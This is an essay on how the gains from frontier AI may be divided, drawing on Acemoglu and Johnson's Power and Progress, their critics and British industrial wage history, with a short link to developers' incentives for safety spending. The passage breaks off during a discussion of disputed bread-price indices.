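# Who gains from frontier AI: what the history of technology predicts, and what it means for safety investment

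## The question and the ideas it rests on

When a technology lets the same number of people produce more, the extra income can go to workers as higher wages, to the owners of the machines as profit, to the inventor as licence fees, or to buyers as lower prices. Economists have disputed the proportions since David Ricardo wrote about machinery in the early nineteenth century, and frontier AI has renewed the dispute. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day, and a frontier AI developer is a company that trains them, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. Training and running these models takes a great deal of compute, meaning chips, data centres and electricity, and only a few firms can raise the capital for it. How the returns are divided matters to workers, taxpayers and investors. It also matters for safety, because the profit a developer expects to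 make affects how much it will spend, or forgo, to keep its models from causing harm.

### The thesis of *Power and Progress*

The best-known attempt to answer the question from history is *Power and Progress* (2023), by Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson, economists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) who shared the 2024 Nobel prize in economics with James Robinson. They argue that there is "nothing automatic about new technologies bringing widespread prosperity", and that whether technologies do so is "an economic, social, and political choice".

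They oppose what they call the productivity bandwagon, the belief that better technology raises productivity and higher productivity raises wages, so everyone benefits. *Rebalancing AI* (2023), an article they adapted from the book, attributes the optimistic forecasts about AI to this belief. They accept that technology can raise productivity but deny that wages automatically follow, because employers base hiring on what one more worker would add, which can stay flat or fall while average output per worker rises.

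Acemoglu and Johnson argue that workers gain only if there are new tasks for people when machines take over old ones, along with countervailing power, political representation and regulation. Countervailing power is the ability of workers, voters, courts or rival firms to make the owners of a technology share its gains or change its use. On their reading of the past thousand years, where these conditions were missing, the gains often went to whoever controlled the technology, such as the lords and clergy who profited from medieval mills and the owners of the first cotton factories.

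"Choice" here covers two decisions, how to divide the gains from existing technology and which technologies to develop, and power affects both. Acemoglu (2025), in *Nobel Lecture*, separates them with a diagram that plots the well-being of a rich group against that of a poor group and draws the frontier of combinations a society can reach. With the technology fixed, stronger unions or a change in what managers regard as fair pay will move the society along the frontier in the poor group's favour. Decisions about which technologies to develop shift the frontier itself. In his account of the United States after 1980, both kinds of change occurred. Firms gained bargaining power over their workers, then developed digital technology mainly in ways that automated work, which tilted the frontier further towards capital owners, managers and the highly skilled. If firms automate tasks that people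 still do better, the frontier can even move inwards, leaving less to divide.

The two accept that technology has made most people better off in the long run. "We are greatly better off than our ancestors", they write in a passage that MIT News' *An AI challenge only humans can solve* (2023) quotes. They object that the gains took decades, sometimes longer than a working life, to reach ordinary people, and did so only after political change.

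The claim is also weaker than a forecast. MIT Stone Center's *What can the early Industrial Revolution teach us about technology and work* (2026), a short restatement of the argument as it applies to AI, claims only that workers are not guaranteed to share in the gains, which is compatible with workers doing well. In a sceptical review, the science-policy scholar Daniel Sarewitz (2023) called *Power and Progress* a "big-theory-of-history book", and a theory that broad is easy to apply loosely. The phrase "a narrow elite captures the gains" therefore needs a precise definition before anyone applies the theory to AI.

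### Three meanings of elite capture

Someone who uses that phrase may be comparing owners with workers, meaning that profits rise while wages do not. The usual measure is the labour share, the part of national income that workers receive as pay; most of the rest goes to owners of capital. The US labour share has fallen markedly since the 1980s, as Axios' *The AI boom belongs to capital, not workers* (2026) reports. *Building Pro-Worker Artificial Intelligence* (Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson, 2026) lists this decline among the trends that many people now fear AI will accelerate.

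The comparison may instead be between the makers of a technology and its users. The relevant measure is consumer surplus, the difference between the most buyers would have paid for something and what they do pay. A customer who would have paid $50 a month for an AI model and pays $20 has a surplus of $30. That surplus appears in neither the developer's accounts nor the labour share.

The gains may also be divided between households. A few households own most of the capital and receive most of the profit, while the rest live mainly on wages. This division differs from the one between owners and workers, because one person can be both. A nurse with a pension fund, for example, earns a wage and indirectly owns small shares of many companies.

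A small example shows how far these comparisons can come apart. Ten weavers in a workshop make 100 pieces of cloth a week, which sell at $10 each. Someone invents a better loom and licenses it to the workshop for $50 a week. The same ten weavers now make 300 pieces, and to sell that many the owners cut the price to $4. The new loom takes less skill to work, so the owners also cut each weaver's wage from $70 to $50. Leaving other costs aside:

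| Per week | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weavers' wages | $700 | $500 | −$200 |
| Workshop owners' profit | $300 | $650 | +$350 |
| Inventor's fee | $0 | $50 | +$50 |
| Gain in buyers' consumer surplus | | | +$1,200 |

Buyers gain in two ways. They save $6 on each of the 100 pieces they used to buy, or $600 in total. They also buy 200 more pieces. If these are worth between $4 and $10 to them, and $7 on average, the surplus averages $3 per piece, which adds another $600.

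As between owners and workers, this is elite capture. Output per weaver has tripled, wages are down by more than a quarter, and the labour share of the workshop's income has dropped from 70 to 42 per cent. As between makers and users it is nothing of the kind. The loom creates $1,400 a week of net value, and the inventor keeps $50 of that, less than 4 per cent, a proportion not far from the economist William Nordhaus's well-known estimate for American innovators. Even the inventor and the workshop owners together gain only $400, against the buyers' $1,200. (The weavers buy cloth too, but if cloth is a small part of their spending, its lower price will not make up for $20 a week in lost pay.)

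Now suppose that the ten weavers own the workshop in equal shares. The figures in the table stay the same, including the fall in the labour share, but each weaver's total income from wages and profit rises from $100 to $115 a week. Whether only a few households gain when wages fall therefore depends on who owns the shares.

Early industrial Britain had something of this mixture. Cotton clothing became cheaper, but Acemoglu and Johnson (2024) found in *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* that the real wages of handloom weavers more than halved between 1806 and 1820. Inventors did not always join the elite. Richard Arkwright and Samuel Crompton both devised new spinning machines, but Arkwright became very rich and Crompton died poor.

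An AI case might look similar. Acemoglu and colleagues imagine a tool that guides people with no special training through inspecting and repairing aircraft. The United States had 161,000 aircraft mechanics and technicians in 2024, with median pay of $79,000, and such a tool would lower the market value of their expertise. Airlines would save money, and presumably passengers eventually would too. The tool maker's earnings would depend largely on whether another firm could sell the airlines something similar.

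### Rent and safety investment

Economists use "rent" to mean income above what it takes to keep a resource in its present use, which usually exists because competitors cannot enter. If investors would keep their money in an AI developer for a return of $10 billion a year, and the developer earns them $15 billion, the extra $5 billion is rent. Large revenue does not imply rent, because a developer can have tens of billions of dollars in sales and spend all of it on chips and staff.

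Any rent from frontier AI lies in the future. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) models a country in which foreign developers draw a large and lasting rent from AI, but the size of that rent is an assumption, because frontier developers lose money today and competition could erode the margin they expect. A rent would also be hard to observe, because economists and tax authorities have no settled method for telling a rent on intellectual property from a competitive return or ordinary profit. The argument about what developers stand to gain is therefore mostly about what they and their investors expect.

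Safety investment is the money, staff and compute that a developer commits, and the delay it accepts, to make harm from its models less likely. It includes alignment research (work on getting a model to pursue the aims people intend for it), testing models for dangerous abilities or behaviour before release, monitoring them once people are using them, and securing them against theft. Some investments are hard to classify because the definition depends on the developer's purpose, which outsiders cannot always see. For example, a model that follows instructions more reliably is safer and also sells better, and guarding a model against theft also protects the developer's trade secrets.

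Delaying a model's release costs its developer income, even though it requires no direct payment, and competition raises that cost. Suppose a model will earn $1 billion a month for twelve months, until newer models displace it, and its developer holds it back for two months of further testing. If the newer models arrive on schedule anyway, the developer loses two of its twelve months of earnings, or $2 billion. If it has no rivals and the same twelve months of earnings simply begin later, it loses only the interest on the postponed income, which at 10 per cent a year is roughly $0.2 billion, a tenth of the loss under competition.

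### From the historical pattern to safety spending

Getting from medieval mills to an AI developer's safety budget takes several inferences, and each of them can fail while the others hold.

The argument starts with productivity and wages. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) finds credible evidence from controlled studies that AI brings substantial gains on particular tasks, but cautions that this does not show that workers will receive the surplus. An employer may raise pay, shorten hours, or expand and hire, but it may also cut staff and keep the difference.

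Even if employers do keep the difference, AI developers may not gain much of it. When a bank replaces its call centre with an AI model, the developer profits from the bank's saving only as far as it can charge for it. Rivals may hold the price down, as may open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters so that others can run them. Chip makers may take a large part of what is left. The evidence about weavers hardly bears on this question, because it concerns pay in the trade that a machine enters, not the profits of the company that makes the machine.

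Which households receive the profit then depends on who owns the shares. Taxes, competition law, labour law and liability for harm also affect who gains, and these rules depend on political power. MIT News reports that Acemoglu and Johnson expect a feedback loop, because those who gain economically from AI can also gain influence over the rules.

The remaining question is whether a developer that expects larger profits will spend more or less on safety, and this is unsettled. Large expected profits give a developer the means to pay for safety and something to lose in a disaster, but they also raise the reward for releasing first. Thin margins would reduce the incentive to race, but would also leave less money for safety.

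A historical pattern predicts the future only if the conditions that produced it still hold. Acemoglu and Johnson specify those conditions fairly exactly for the British weavers. The power loom took over the weavers' work, and industry created few new tasks for people until the railways of the 1830s. Workers had no legal right to bargain collectively, and before 1832 fewer than one British man in ten could vote. In most rich democracies today, nearly every adult citizen can vote and unions are legal. But no weaver faced a machine that might later take over his next trade too, and no cotton mill owner had to raise as much capital as a modern data centre requires. Some of these differences favour wider sharing of the gains and others do not, so counting them is of little use until we know which conditions determined what happened to the weavers.

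Acemoglu argues that the same shock can push two societies' institutions in opposite directions if the societies start from different places. Costa Rica and Guatemala had both belonged to the Kingdom of Guatemala. After independence, Guatemala developed much more extractive and repressive institutions, in part because the two already differed in the size of their farms and of their Indigenous populations. He suggests that AI may be another such "critical juncture", at which small initial differences grow into large ones. If he is right, the pattern in *Power and Progress* could hold for AI in one country but not in its neighbour.

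## Why higher productivity does not always raise wages

Acemoglu and Johnson base their account of the handloom weavers on a general theory of wages, which starts with how employers decide whether to hire.

### What one more worker adds

The value of a worker's marginal product is the income that one more worker would bring in. Acemoglu and Johnson point out that no theorem guarantees that it moves together with output per worker, the usual measure of productivity, though economists generally presume it does. They add that automation widens the gap between the two.

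Suppose an insurer receives 1,200 claims a day and has 100 clerks, who settle ten each. Each of the 200 claims left over costs it $20 in penalties, so it would pay up to $200 a day for another clerk. The insurer then buys software that settles routine claims for $8 each. It gives the software 1,000 claims, keeps 20 clerks for the 200 that need human judgement, and lets the other 80 clerks go. Measured productivity rises sixfold, from 10 claims per clerk a day to 60. But an extra clerk would now save the insurer only $80 a day, by taking over ten routine claims from the software, so that is the most it would pay for one.

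A tool that helped the clerks with their work could have reduced hiring too. If it doubled each clerk's speed, 60 clerks could settle every claim and a sixty-first would add nothing. The insurer would want more than 60 only if it had more claims to settle, for instance because it cut premiums and won customers.

An economy's average wage equals output per worker multiplied by the labour share. If output per worker is $100,000 a year and the labour share is 60 per cent, the average wage is $60,000. If automation then raises output per worker by 10 per cent but cuts the labour share to 50 per cent, the average wage falls to $55,000. At that share, output per worker would have to rise by 20 per cent to keep the average wage at $60,000.

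In many textbook models, higher productivity always raises wages. These models use the Cobb-Douglas production function, Y = A·K^α·L^(1−α), where Y is output, A the general level of technology, K capital and L labour. In competitive markets the labour share is then 1 − α, and since α is constant, wages rise in step with output per worker. In his Nobel lecture, Acemoglu uses a version in which α depends on the technology in use. Automation raises α, so it can raise output per worker and lower wages at the same time.

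### Displacement, cost savings and new tasks

In *Automation and New Tasks*, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019) divide production into tasks to work out when wages fall. Making a car, for example, involves designing it, buying parts, assembling them and welding them. A firm gives each task to whichever worker or machine does it most cheaply. When automation lets a machine do a task that previously needed a person, the workers who did the task lose that work, which is the displacement effect. The task also becomes cheaper, so output grows and firms want more of the work that people still do, which is the productivity effect.

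Pascual Restrepo gives a formula for the balance between the two. Restrepo (2023), in *Automation*, a review of research on the subject, also allows for changes in the mix of products and for workers moving between tasks. Without those, his formula reduces to:

change in a group's wage = (growth of total output − share of the group's tasks that machines take over) ÷ (λ + ε)

Here λ measures how easily firms can substitute one task for another, and ε measures how strongly the group's labour supply responds to pay. A group that loses a tenth of its tasks keeps the same wage only if total output grows by a tenth.

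Suppose that clerks receive a fifth of all wages, that software takes over a tenth of their tasks, that the labour share is 60 per cent, and that λ + ε equals 1. Suppose also that firms compete and can buy as many machines as they want at a constant price. Neither the firms nor the owners of the machines can then hold on to the savings, which reach workers as higher real wages. The approximate changes in pay are:

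| | Clerks | Other workers | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clerks cannot change jobs; software is 25% cheaper | −7.4% | +2.6% | +0.6% |
| Clerks cannot change jobs; software is 5% cheaper | −7.9% | +2.1% | +0.1% |
| Clerks can change jobs freely; software is 25% cheaper | +0.6% | +0.6% | +0.6% |

The clerks lose almost as much from the cheap software as from the expensive software, because the savings spread across the whole economy while only the clerks lose work. Being able to move to other tasks protects them much more than cheaper software does. Restrepo's general result is that automation lowers a group's real wage only if its members cannot easily move to other tasks and the cost savings are small. In this example, even large savings can count as small, because clerks who could not move would break even only if the software did their work at roughly a fiftieth of their cost.

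Acemoglu and Restrepo call automation "so-so" if it displaces workers but saves little money, as in the second row of the table. A firm has reason to install any machine that is even slightly cheaper than a worker, so such machines can spread widely while adding almost nothing to national income. A machine that saves little is therefore worse for the average wage than one that displaces the same number of people but saves a lot.

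In the British cotton industry, spinning 100 pounds of cotton took over 50,000 hours of work in the early 1700s and about 300 hours with the machines of the mid-1790s, according to Acemoglu and Johnson. Cheap yarn created a boom in handloom weaving, which people could learn quickly and do at home, and many former spinners took it up. The power loom was hardly faster than a handloom in the first decade of the nineteenth century. By the mid-1820s it was up to seven and a half times as productive, but the weavers, unlike the earlier spinners, had no comparable trade to move into, since machines already did much of the spinning.

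New tasks for people counteract displacement because they raise what an extra worker can add. Acemoglu's usual example is the US car industry. In a lecture summarised by Markus Academy (2023), he argues that electrification and the modern factory created new tasks in car making, but that in the 1980s firms automated without creating enough new ones. Improving machines already in use, such as by replacing a steam engine with an electric motor, also raises output without taking tasks away from workers.

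The evidence for displacement is fairly strong within industries. Restrepo reports that when a US industry went from no robots to ten per thousand workers, its value added rose by 12.5 per cent, while its employment fell by 6.25 per cent and its labour share by 5 percentage points. *Tasks, Automation, and the Rise in US Wage Inequality* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2022) attributes between 50 and 70 per cent of the changes in the US wage structure over four decades to the declining relative wages of workers whose routine tasks firms automated.

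The average wage can rise despite relative decline, and it does in every row of the table. Restrepo shows that it must rise in any competitive economy with constant returns to scale where capital is available without limit at a constant price. Caselli and Manning (2019) reach a similar conclusion in *Robot arithmetic*. Under assumptions they consider plausible, new technology raises average wages if investment goods get cheaper relative to consumer goods, as they have in the data, and it is unlikely to lower every worker's wage.

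This is the best theoretical argument for optimism, and it considerably narrows the pessimistic case. For the average wage to fall from $60,000 to $55,000, as in the earlier example, something has to stop the savings from reaching workers. Machines, or the land or electricity they need, might be so scarce that their price rises, or a few firms might have enough market power to keep the savings. The argument also assumes that the set of available technologies is fixed. Acemoglu's *Capital and Wages* gives examples in which a larger stock of capital lowers wages because it leads firms to automate more.

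### Who has to compete for whom

In Restrepo's version of the task model, employers have no power over wages and pay the market rate. Acemoglu and Johnson add bargaining, which affects wages even when new technology makes workers more valuable.

Suppose a worker adds $200 a day to an employer's income and could earn $120 in other work. If many employers want such workers, they will bid the wage up to nearly $200. If only one employer wants them, it can offer little more than $120, unless the workers organise and negotiate. Splitting the $80 difference evenly would give each worker $160.

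Now a new machine raises the value of the worker's contribution to $300, and nothing changes elsewhere. Competing employers bid the wage up to nearly $300, while an even split between worker and employer gives a wage of $210. The single employer facing unorganised workers still pays about $120 and keeps the whole gain, though this may not last, because its profits may attract other firms.

Acemoglu and Johnson find something close to the single-employer case in early industrial Lancashire. Contemporary sources describe an agreement among factory owners not to hire workers who had left another employer in the area. The law banned such agreements, but the government did not enforce it against employers.

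New technology can also directly change the balance of power between employers and workers. If every insurer buys the same software, a clerk's other job options get worse along with the current job, and the $120 falls. An employer who cannot see how hard people work may pay them above the going rate so that they fear losing the job. Cheap surveillance removes the reason for that premium. In some models that Acemoglu and Johnson cite, higher productivity can even go with lower pay when employers can coerce their workers.

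### Who decides what gets built

So far this section has taken the choice of machine as given. Acemoglu and Johnson argue that wealthy, high-status people influence which machines engineers develop, and they see two reasons why that influence may work against everyone else.

One reason higher productivity may not raise wages is that the owners of industry choose technologies in their own interest. Suppose they can develop one of two technologies. The first would bring owners $60 billion a year and workers $40 billion, and the second would bring owners $50 billion and workers $80 billion. The second is worth $30 billion more in total, but the owners will prefer the first unless someone compensates them. A transfer of $15 billion from workers to owners would leave both sides better off with the second technology. In his Nobel lecture, Acemoglu explains why such a deal may fail. The government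 may have no tax that moves the money without damaging production. The owners may also fear that richer workers would gain political power and stop the payments.

Acemoglu and Johnson also emphasize what they call the power of vision. Prominent people persuade investors, politicians and engineers to share their idea of what a technology is for, sometimes against the evidence. Their main example is Ferdinand de Lesseps, the French diplomat behind the Suez Canal, whose certainty led his backers into a disastrous attempt to build a canal in Panama. A review from the Independent Institute, a think tank, criticizes Acemoglu and Johnson for giving too little weight to the unusual circumstances in which Lesseps worked.

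The productivity bandwagon is a vision of this kind. In lecture slides for UNU-WIDER, a United Nations research institute, Acemoglu notes that anyone who believes in it should welcome almost every technical advance. He quotes Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn, who says "Could we have a bad twenty years? Absolutely," but adds that the future will still be better than the present for those who work towards progress. In an interview described in MIT Learn's *AI Is Not Improving Productivity* (2026), Acemoglu warns that current incentives push AI towards automation and centralisation by default.

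### Can anyone steer innovation?

The economics writer Noah Smith doubts that there are alternative technologies to choose from. In Noahpinion's *Book review*, he says he could not find a single case in *Power and Progress* of a government or union pushing a firm to develop a different technology for workers' benefit. He sees no reason to think the inventors of the telegraph had kinder motives than those of the power loom. He also thinks no one can know in advance which inventions will create more work than they destroy. Some leading experts expected AI to replace radiologists within a few years, but demand for radiologists boomed as the tools arrived. Officials who tried to assess technologies before they existed would be guessing, and would delay the firms waiting for their decisions.

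Acemoglu and Johnson argue that the direction of technology responds to economic incentives and to the bargaining power of those it affects, so it can change without foresight from officials. In the nineteenth-century United States, skilled craftsmen were scarce, so manufacturers standardised parts and processes to let unskilled people do the work. They could do this for profit, without wanting to help workers.

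Smith replies that British textile machines also let unskilled people do skilled work, and that the book never explains the difference. This is a serious problem, because if historians can tell a labour-replacing machine from a helpful one only by what happened to wages, the theory explains nothing. Research on patents partly solves it. Restrepo describes work by Dechezleprêtre and colleagues, who used the text of patents to identify inventions that substitute for labour. A rise of one percentage point in the share of such patents in an industry went with a fall of 1.3 points in its labour share. So descriptions of inventions give some indication of their effects on average, but judging a single invention before it exists is much harder.

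The evidence on robots is also in dispute. Smith lists studies from countries including Canada, Spain and Japan in which firms that adopted robots employed more people. Restrepo would expect this even if robots reduced total employment, because adopters take business from their rivals. Suppose two firms employ 100 people each. One installs robots, cuts its prices, wins half of the other's customers and grows to 110 employees, while the other shrinks to 50. Comparing the two would suggest that robots create jobs, although total employment has fallen from 200 to 160. Restrepo, who developed much of the theory with Acemoglu, is right about these comparisons, but his argument does not account for every study on Smith's list. Mann and Püttmann (2018), for example, found that automation raised employment across local labour markets.

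Smith would rather share the gains afterwards, through stronger bargaining institutions or wage subsidies funded by taxes on capital income. He adds that if entrepreneurs have any foresight, a wage subsidy would also encourage them to develop technologies that make workers more valuable. In a passage he quotes, Acemoglu and Johnson concede that automation taxes are not currently practical because automation is so hard to distinguish from other uses of digital technology. The two sides disagree less than the tone of the Noahpinion review suggests. Smith allows that incentives might influence what firms invent, and mainly doubts that anyone can target them well.

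In *Economists Being Economists*, Sarewitz objects that nobody "chooses", in the ordinary sense, the technologies that shape a country's wages. He argues that they emerge from a tangle of institutions, interests and beliefs. In his view, calling an outcome "not inevitable" is a truism and does not show that any particular alternative was achievable. He also observes that in the book's later chapters, firms adopt worker-friendly technologies when tight labour markets and politically powerful workers force them to.

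Acemoglu can accept most of this argument. In his Nobel lecture, he describes the direction of technology as a collective choice that depends on institutions, market structures, norms and ideologies, so no individual has to select the outcome. But if worker-friendly technology mostly follows from workers' strength, that direction depends largely on who has power, and urging technologists to choose better will achieve little by itself.

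### When the theory predicts narrow gains

Power then has to explain much of the outcome, and Smith thinks the book defines it too loosely. Acemoglu and Johnson describe power as the ability to achieve one's objectives, so if two people want the same loaf of bread, power determines who gets it. Smith complains that any outcome would count as evidence of power under this definition. He is also bewildered that they group persuasion with slavery. The political scientist Henry Farrell, in Crooked Timber's *Dr. Pangloss’s Panopticon* (2024), responds that Smith has misunderstood their account of power and so gives an incomplete version of their argument. Even if Farrell is right, the theory can predict who will gain only if observers can check its conditions beforehand.

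The conditions below meet that test reasonably well. "Narrow gains" here concerns only owners and workers, and means that owners gain while most workers gain little or lose. The theory predicts narrower gains the more of these conditions hold:

1. The technology mainly takes over tasks that people already do, and few new tasks for people appear alongside it.
2. Displaced workers cannot move to other work that pays about as well, because they lack the skills, live too far away, or would face the same machines there. If they can move freely and employers compete for them, even automation should raise everyone's pay.
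3. The machines cost only slightly less than the workers they replace, so the rest of the economy grows too little to make up for the lost work.
4. Machines, or the things needed to build and run them, are scarce or under the control of a few firms, so that cost savings become income for their owners. If they are plentiful and firms compete, the average wage should rise even though some groups lose.
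5. Employers do not have to compete for workers, and workers cannot organise. Owners can then keep the gains even from a technology that makes each worker more valuable.
6. The people who decide which technologies to develop expect to profit from replacing workers, and neither workers nor voters can change those incentives.

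## What the historical record shows about who gained

Acemoglu and Johnson build most of their argument about who gains on five episodes: medieval English mills and farming, the cotton gin, the British Industrial Revolution, the United States after the Second World War, and the digital period since about 1980. The evidence for these episodes is very uneven. The largest collection of historical English wages has nearly 40,000 observations, but Paker, Stephenson and Wallis (2025), in *Predictive Modeling the Past*, count only three observations of labourers' pay for the 1240s.

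### Medieval mills and the Black Death

Between 1100 and 1300, mills took over heavy work that people and animals had done. Lords and monasteries owned many of them and could often stop tenants from taking their grain elsewhere. Fulling mills, which pounded woollen cloth in water to thicken it, were common by the early 1300s, according to *The Wheels of Change* (2022), and the cloth industry moved from the towns of the eastern plains to hilly districts in the north and west. Acemoglu and Johnson argue that the living standards of most peasants barely improved, because a small elite took most of the extra output.

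Paul Seabright, an economist at the Toulouse School of Economics, flatly denies in a review for the TLS (2023) that medieval elites could hold peasants at subsistence level. He points out that peasants' real wages in Western Europe rose substantially after the Black Death, which reached England in 1348. Wages began to fall again more than a century later, and he attributes this to population growth because feudalism had not been restored.

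The plague came after the period in dispute, so it isn't evidence about who profited from the mills, but it does suggest that the number of workers mattered a great deal. Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson find in *When Did Growth Begin?* (2021) that English real wages fell between 1250 and 1300 as the population grew, rose while repeated plagues halved the population, and fell again as the population recovered after 1450. By 1630 wages and population were almost exactly where they had been in 1300.

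Their simplest model has a fixed amount of land, Z, and a wage W = (1 − α)·A·(Z/L)^α, where L is the number of workers, A is productivity and α is the share of output that goes to landowners. Suppose α is a half, and 100 families grow 100 cartloads of grain. The landowners receive 50 and each family half a cartload. If the number of families doubles, the harvest rises only to 141, because each family has less land to work. The landowners now receive about 71 cartloads, and each family gets 0.35. Landowners have become 41 per cent richer and each family 29 per cent poorer, without any new technology or new privilege. (Why a few people owned the land is a political question that the model leaves open.)

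Bouscasse and colleagues estimate that productivity did not grow between 1250 and 1590. If so, there was little extra output per worker for lords to capture in the later 1200s, though many mills are older than that. But the estimate may not hold, because when Paker and colleagues repeated the calculation with their own wage series, they found that productivity surged and then declined after the Black Death. They also found that unskilled pay rose faster and further than skilled pay. Parliament tried to cap wages in 1351, but labour was too scarce for the cap to hold. The medieval case is therefore fairly good evidence that labour scarcity can defeat a powerful elite, but it is weak evidence about who gained from mills.

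### The cotton gin

The cotton gin, which Eli Whitney patented in 1794, separates cotton fibre from its seeds. The American cotton crop grew from 2 million pounds in 1791 to 182 million in 1821, according to figures Acemoglu and Johnson quote from the historian S. D. Chapman. By 1830 the United States supplied 80 per cent of Britain's raw cotton, up from just over half in 1815.

Planters, British mill owners and people who bought cotton clothes gained from the cotton gin, but the enslaved people who grew the cotton did not. Acemoglu and Johnson criticise economic historians who describe the cotton boom without mentioning that slavery intensified or that slaveholders forced people to move across the Deep South. Wider gains could not begin until slavery ended in 1865, about seventy years after the gin was patented, and Acemoglu and Johnson trace lasting damage to the region's political institutions.

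The cotton gin automated the cleaning of cotton, but it made work in the fields more valuable. If the field workers had been free to leave, planters would have had to compete to hire them, and their pay should have risen. The gains were narrow because the workers were enslaved, and the gin made slavery more profitable by increasing the demand for labour.

### Weavers and factory workers in Britain

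Control of the machines shifted towards the rich early in the British cotton industry. Spinners told a parliamentary committee in 1780 that the jennies, small machines for use at home, were in the hands of the poor, while the patent machines were generally in the hands of the rich. The later spinning machines were expensive, and their owners put them in factories, some of which employed over a thousand people. Cotton grew from about 1 per cent of the British economy in the early 1780s to 7 or 8 per cent in 1811–13.

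Handloom weavers earned 240 old pence (£1) a week in 1806 and 99 pence in 1820. Factory workers earned about 120 pence in both years. Acemoglu and Johnson calculate that average pay across the two groups fell from 200 pence to 108. After allowing for prices, even the factory workers were about 10 per cent worse off in 1820 than in 1806, and they saw little improvement until about 1850.

The power loom, the usual explanation for the handloom weavers' decline, only partly fits the dates. Piece rates for muslin in Bolton were already falling soon after 1800, and a family of six weavers near Colne who could earn 52 shillings a week in 1814 could earn only 25 in 1819. Yet Britain had just 2,400 power looms in 1813, when it had 212,000 handloom weavers, and only 14,150 power looms in 1820. Other causes must explain much of the early fall in pay. The number of handloom weavers rose from 184,000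 in 1806 to 240,000 in 1820, and the end of the Napoleonic Wars in 1815 presumably brought soldiers home to look for work. The power loom better explains why the weavers' pay never recovered, as Britain had at least 100,000 power looms by 1833.

The weavers also lost the gains that an earlier machine had given them. Their weekly pay was 75 pence in 1770, before cheap machine-spun yarn created the boom in weaving. It peaked at 276 pence in 1805 and was back to 75 pence by 1830 (Crafts, 2020, *Slow Real Wage Growth during the Industrial Revolution*). Farm labourers' money wages had roughly doubled in the meantime, so the weavers were much worse off relative to other workers than they had been in 1770.

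The owners' gains are harder to measure. Acemoglu and Johnson write of huge profits for successful entrepreneurs but concede that no complete series exists. *Engels' pause* (Allen, 2009) cites work by Knick Harley in which business records from the cotton industry imply an average return of 9 to 13 per cent a year. That return is good but not spectacular. Competition led mill owners to pass much of the saving on to cloth buyers, many of whom lived abroad.

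### Engels' pause

The weavers were one trade, and the claim that machines enriched a narrow elite needs evidence about workers in general. Robert Allen, an economic historian, gave the name "Engels' pause" to the decades when British output per worker grew and wages hardly did, after Friedrich Engels, who described the misery of industrial workers in 1845. His figures are:

| | 1780–1840 | 1840–1900 |
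|---|---|---|
| Output per worker | +46% | +90% |
| Average real wage | +12% | +123% |

From 1780 to 1900, output per worker rose by about 177 per cent and real wages by about 150 per cent, so wages almost caught up. But someone who started work in 1780 would have seen little of that wage growth. On Allen's estimates, labour's share of national income fell from about 60 per cent in the late eighteenth century to about half in the middle of the nineteenth, then recovered by 1900. The rate of profit rose from near 10 per cent to over 20 per cent.

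Allen attributes both the pause and its end to the supply of capital. The new technology needed machines and buildings, which were scarce, so their owners earned high returns. Savings came mainly from property income, so these profits paid for further investment. By the middle of the century, capital had caught up with what the technology required, and wages began to rise with output. On Allen's account, capital in Britain was too scarce for Restrepo's optimistic result about average wages to hold.

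In Allen's account, the pause could end without any change in political power. Acemoglu and Johnson give more weight to new tasks, such as those on the railways, and to the spread of voting rights and trade unions. The timing somewhat favours Allen's explanation, or at least the railways, over political change. Economic historians broadly agree that real wages were growing steadily from the mid- or late 1830s, when most working men still had no vote. Political change came too late to have started this growth, though it may explain why it lasted.

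In 2020 Nicholas Crafts re-estimated the pause with better data on national output and found it much milder. He corrected Allen's figure of 46 per cent to 39, and the newer data lower it to 38. His own comparison runs from 1770 to 1840, over which output per worker rose by 43.9 per cent and real earnings by 27.1 per cent.

He also measures wages by dividing pay by the price of what the economy produces, which is necessary to find labour's share of national income. Real earnings usually mean pay divided by the price of what workers buy, and in Britain these two prices moved apart. Suppose a worker's daily pay rises from 100 pence to 110 while the price of bread stays the same and the price of cloth halves. If the worker buys mostly bread, living standards rise by only about 10 per cent, but an employer who sells cloth must sell more than twice as many yards to pay the wage.

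Between 1770 and 1840, wages measured against the prices of British output rose by 39.8 per cent, nearly as much as output per worker. Labour's share of income was 61.0 per cent in 1770, 55.8 in 1800 and 59.2 in 1840. Capital's share grew from 17.2 per cent in 1770 to 31.3 in 1860, while land's fell from 21.8 to 8.5. Crafts calls this a redistribution "between vieux riche and nouveau riche". Part of what British workers failed to gain went to foreign customers, because the quantity of imports that a given quantity of British exports could buy fell by 44 per cent between 1801 and 1840.

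Crafts has a stronger case than Allen on the labour share because he uses the same prices for wages and output, which Allen lacked the data to do. This removes the best-known evidence that British capitalists took their gains from workers. But workers still gained little. By 1820, after fifty years of famous inventions, real earnings had risen by only 11.6 per cent. Crafts attributes this mainly to slow productivity growth, which totalled 15.9 per cent over the same period. Steam power, for example, added about 0.02 percentage points a year to productivity growth between 1800 and 1830.

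### Why the wage series disagree

The estimates of how much real wages grew differ by a factor of four:

| Wage series | 1780–1840 | 1815–1851 |
|---|---|---|
| Feinstein | +12% | +21% |
| Allen | +18% | +25% |
| Humphries and Weisdorf | +35% | not available |
| Clark | +46.5% | +51% |

Output per worker grew by 38 or 39 per cent between 1780 and 1840. Wages grew much more slowly than that on Feinstein's figures but faster on those of the economic historian Gregory Clark, so whether there was a pause in wage growth at all depends on which series is used.

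Feinstein and Clark have very similar estimates of money wages, and Allen adopts Feinstein's. They disagree about prices, mostly for the years after 1815, and above all about the price of bread. Retail bread prices survive, but Clark does not trust them because he suspects that the quality of loaves changed, so he infers the cost of bread from the price of wheat. In *Pessimism Preserved*, Allen compares the two price indices item by item and builds a third from the best parts of each. His index is much closer to Feinstein's than to Clark's.

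Acemoglu and Johnson side with Allen, partly because the law defined a standard loaf, so its quality was known. They add that better milling and more competition among millers made flour cheaper relative to wheat, which would explain why bread and wheat prices diverged. Clark had also put bread and flour at only 18.5 per cent of a working family's budget, based partly on a political pamphlet from 1734, while Allen puts them at 28.5 per cent. Clark later raised his figure but kept his bread prices. Some of his other work improved on earlier work, especially on rents, for which he used records of what tenants of charities actually paid.

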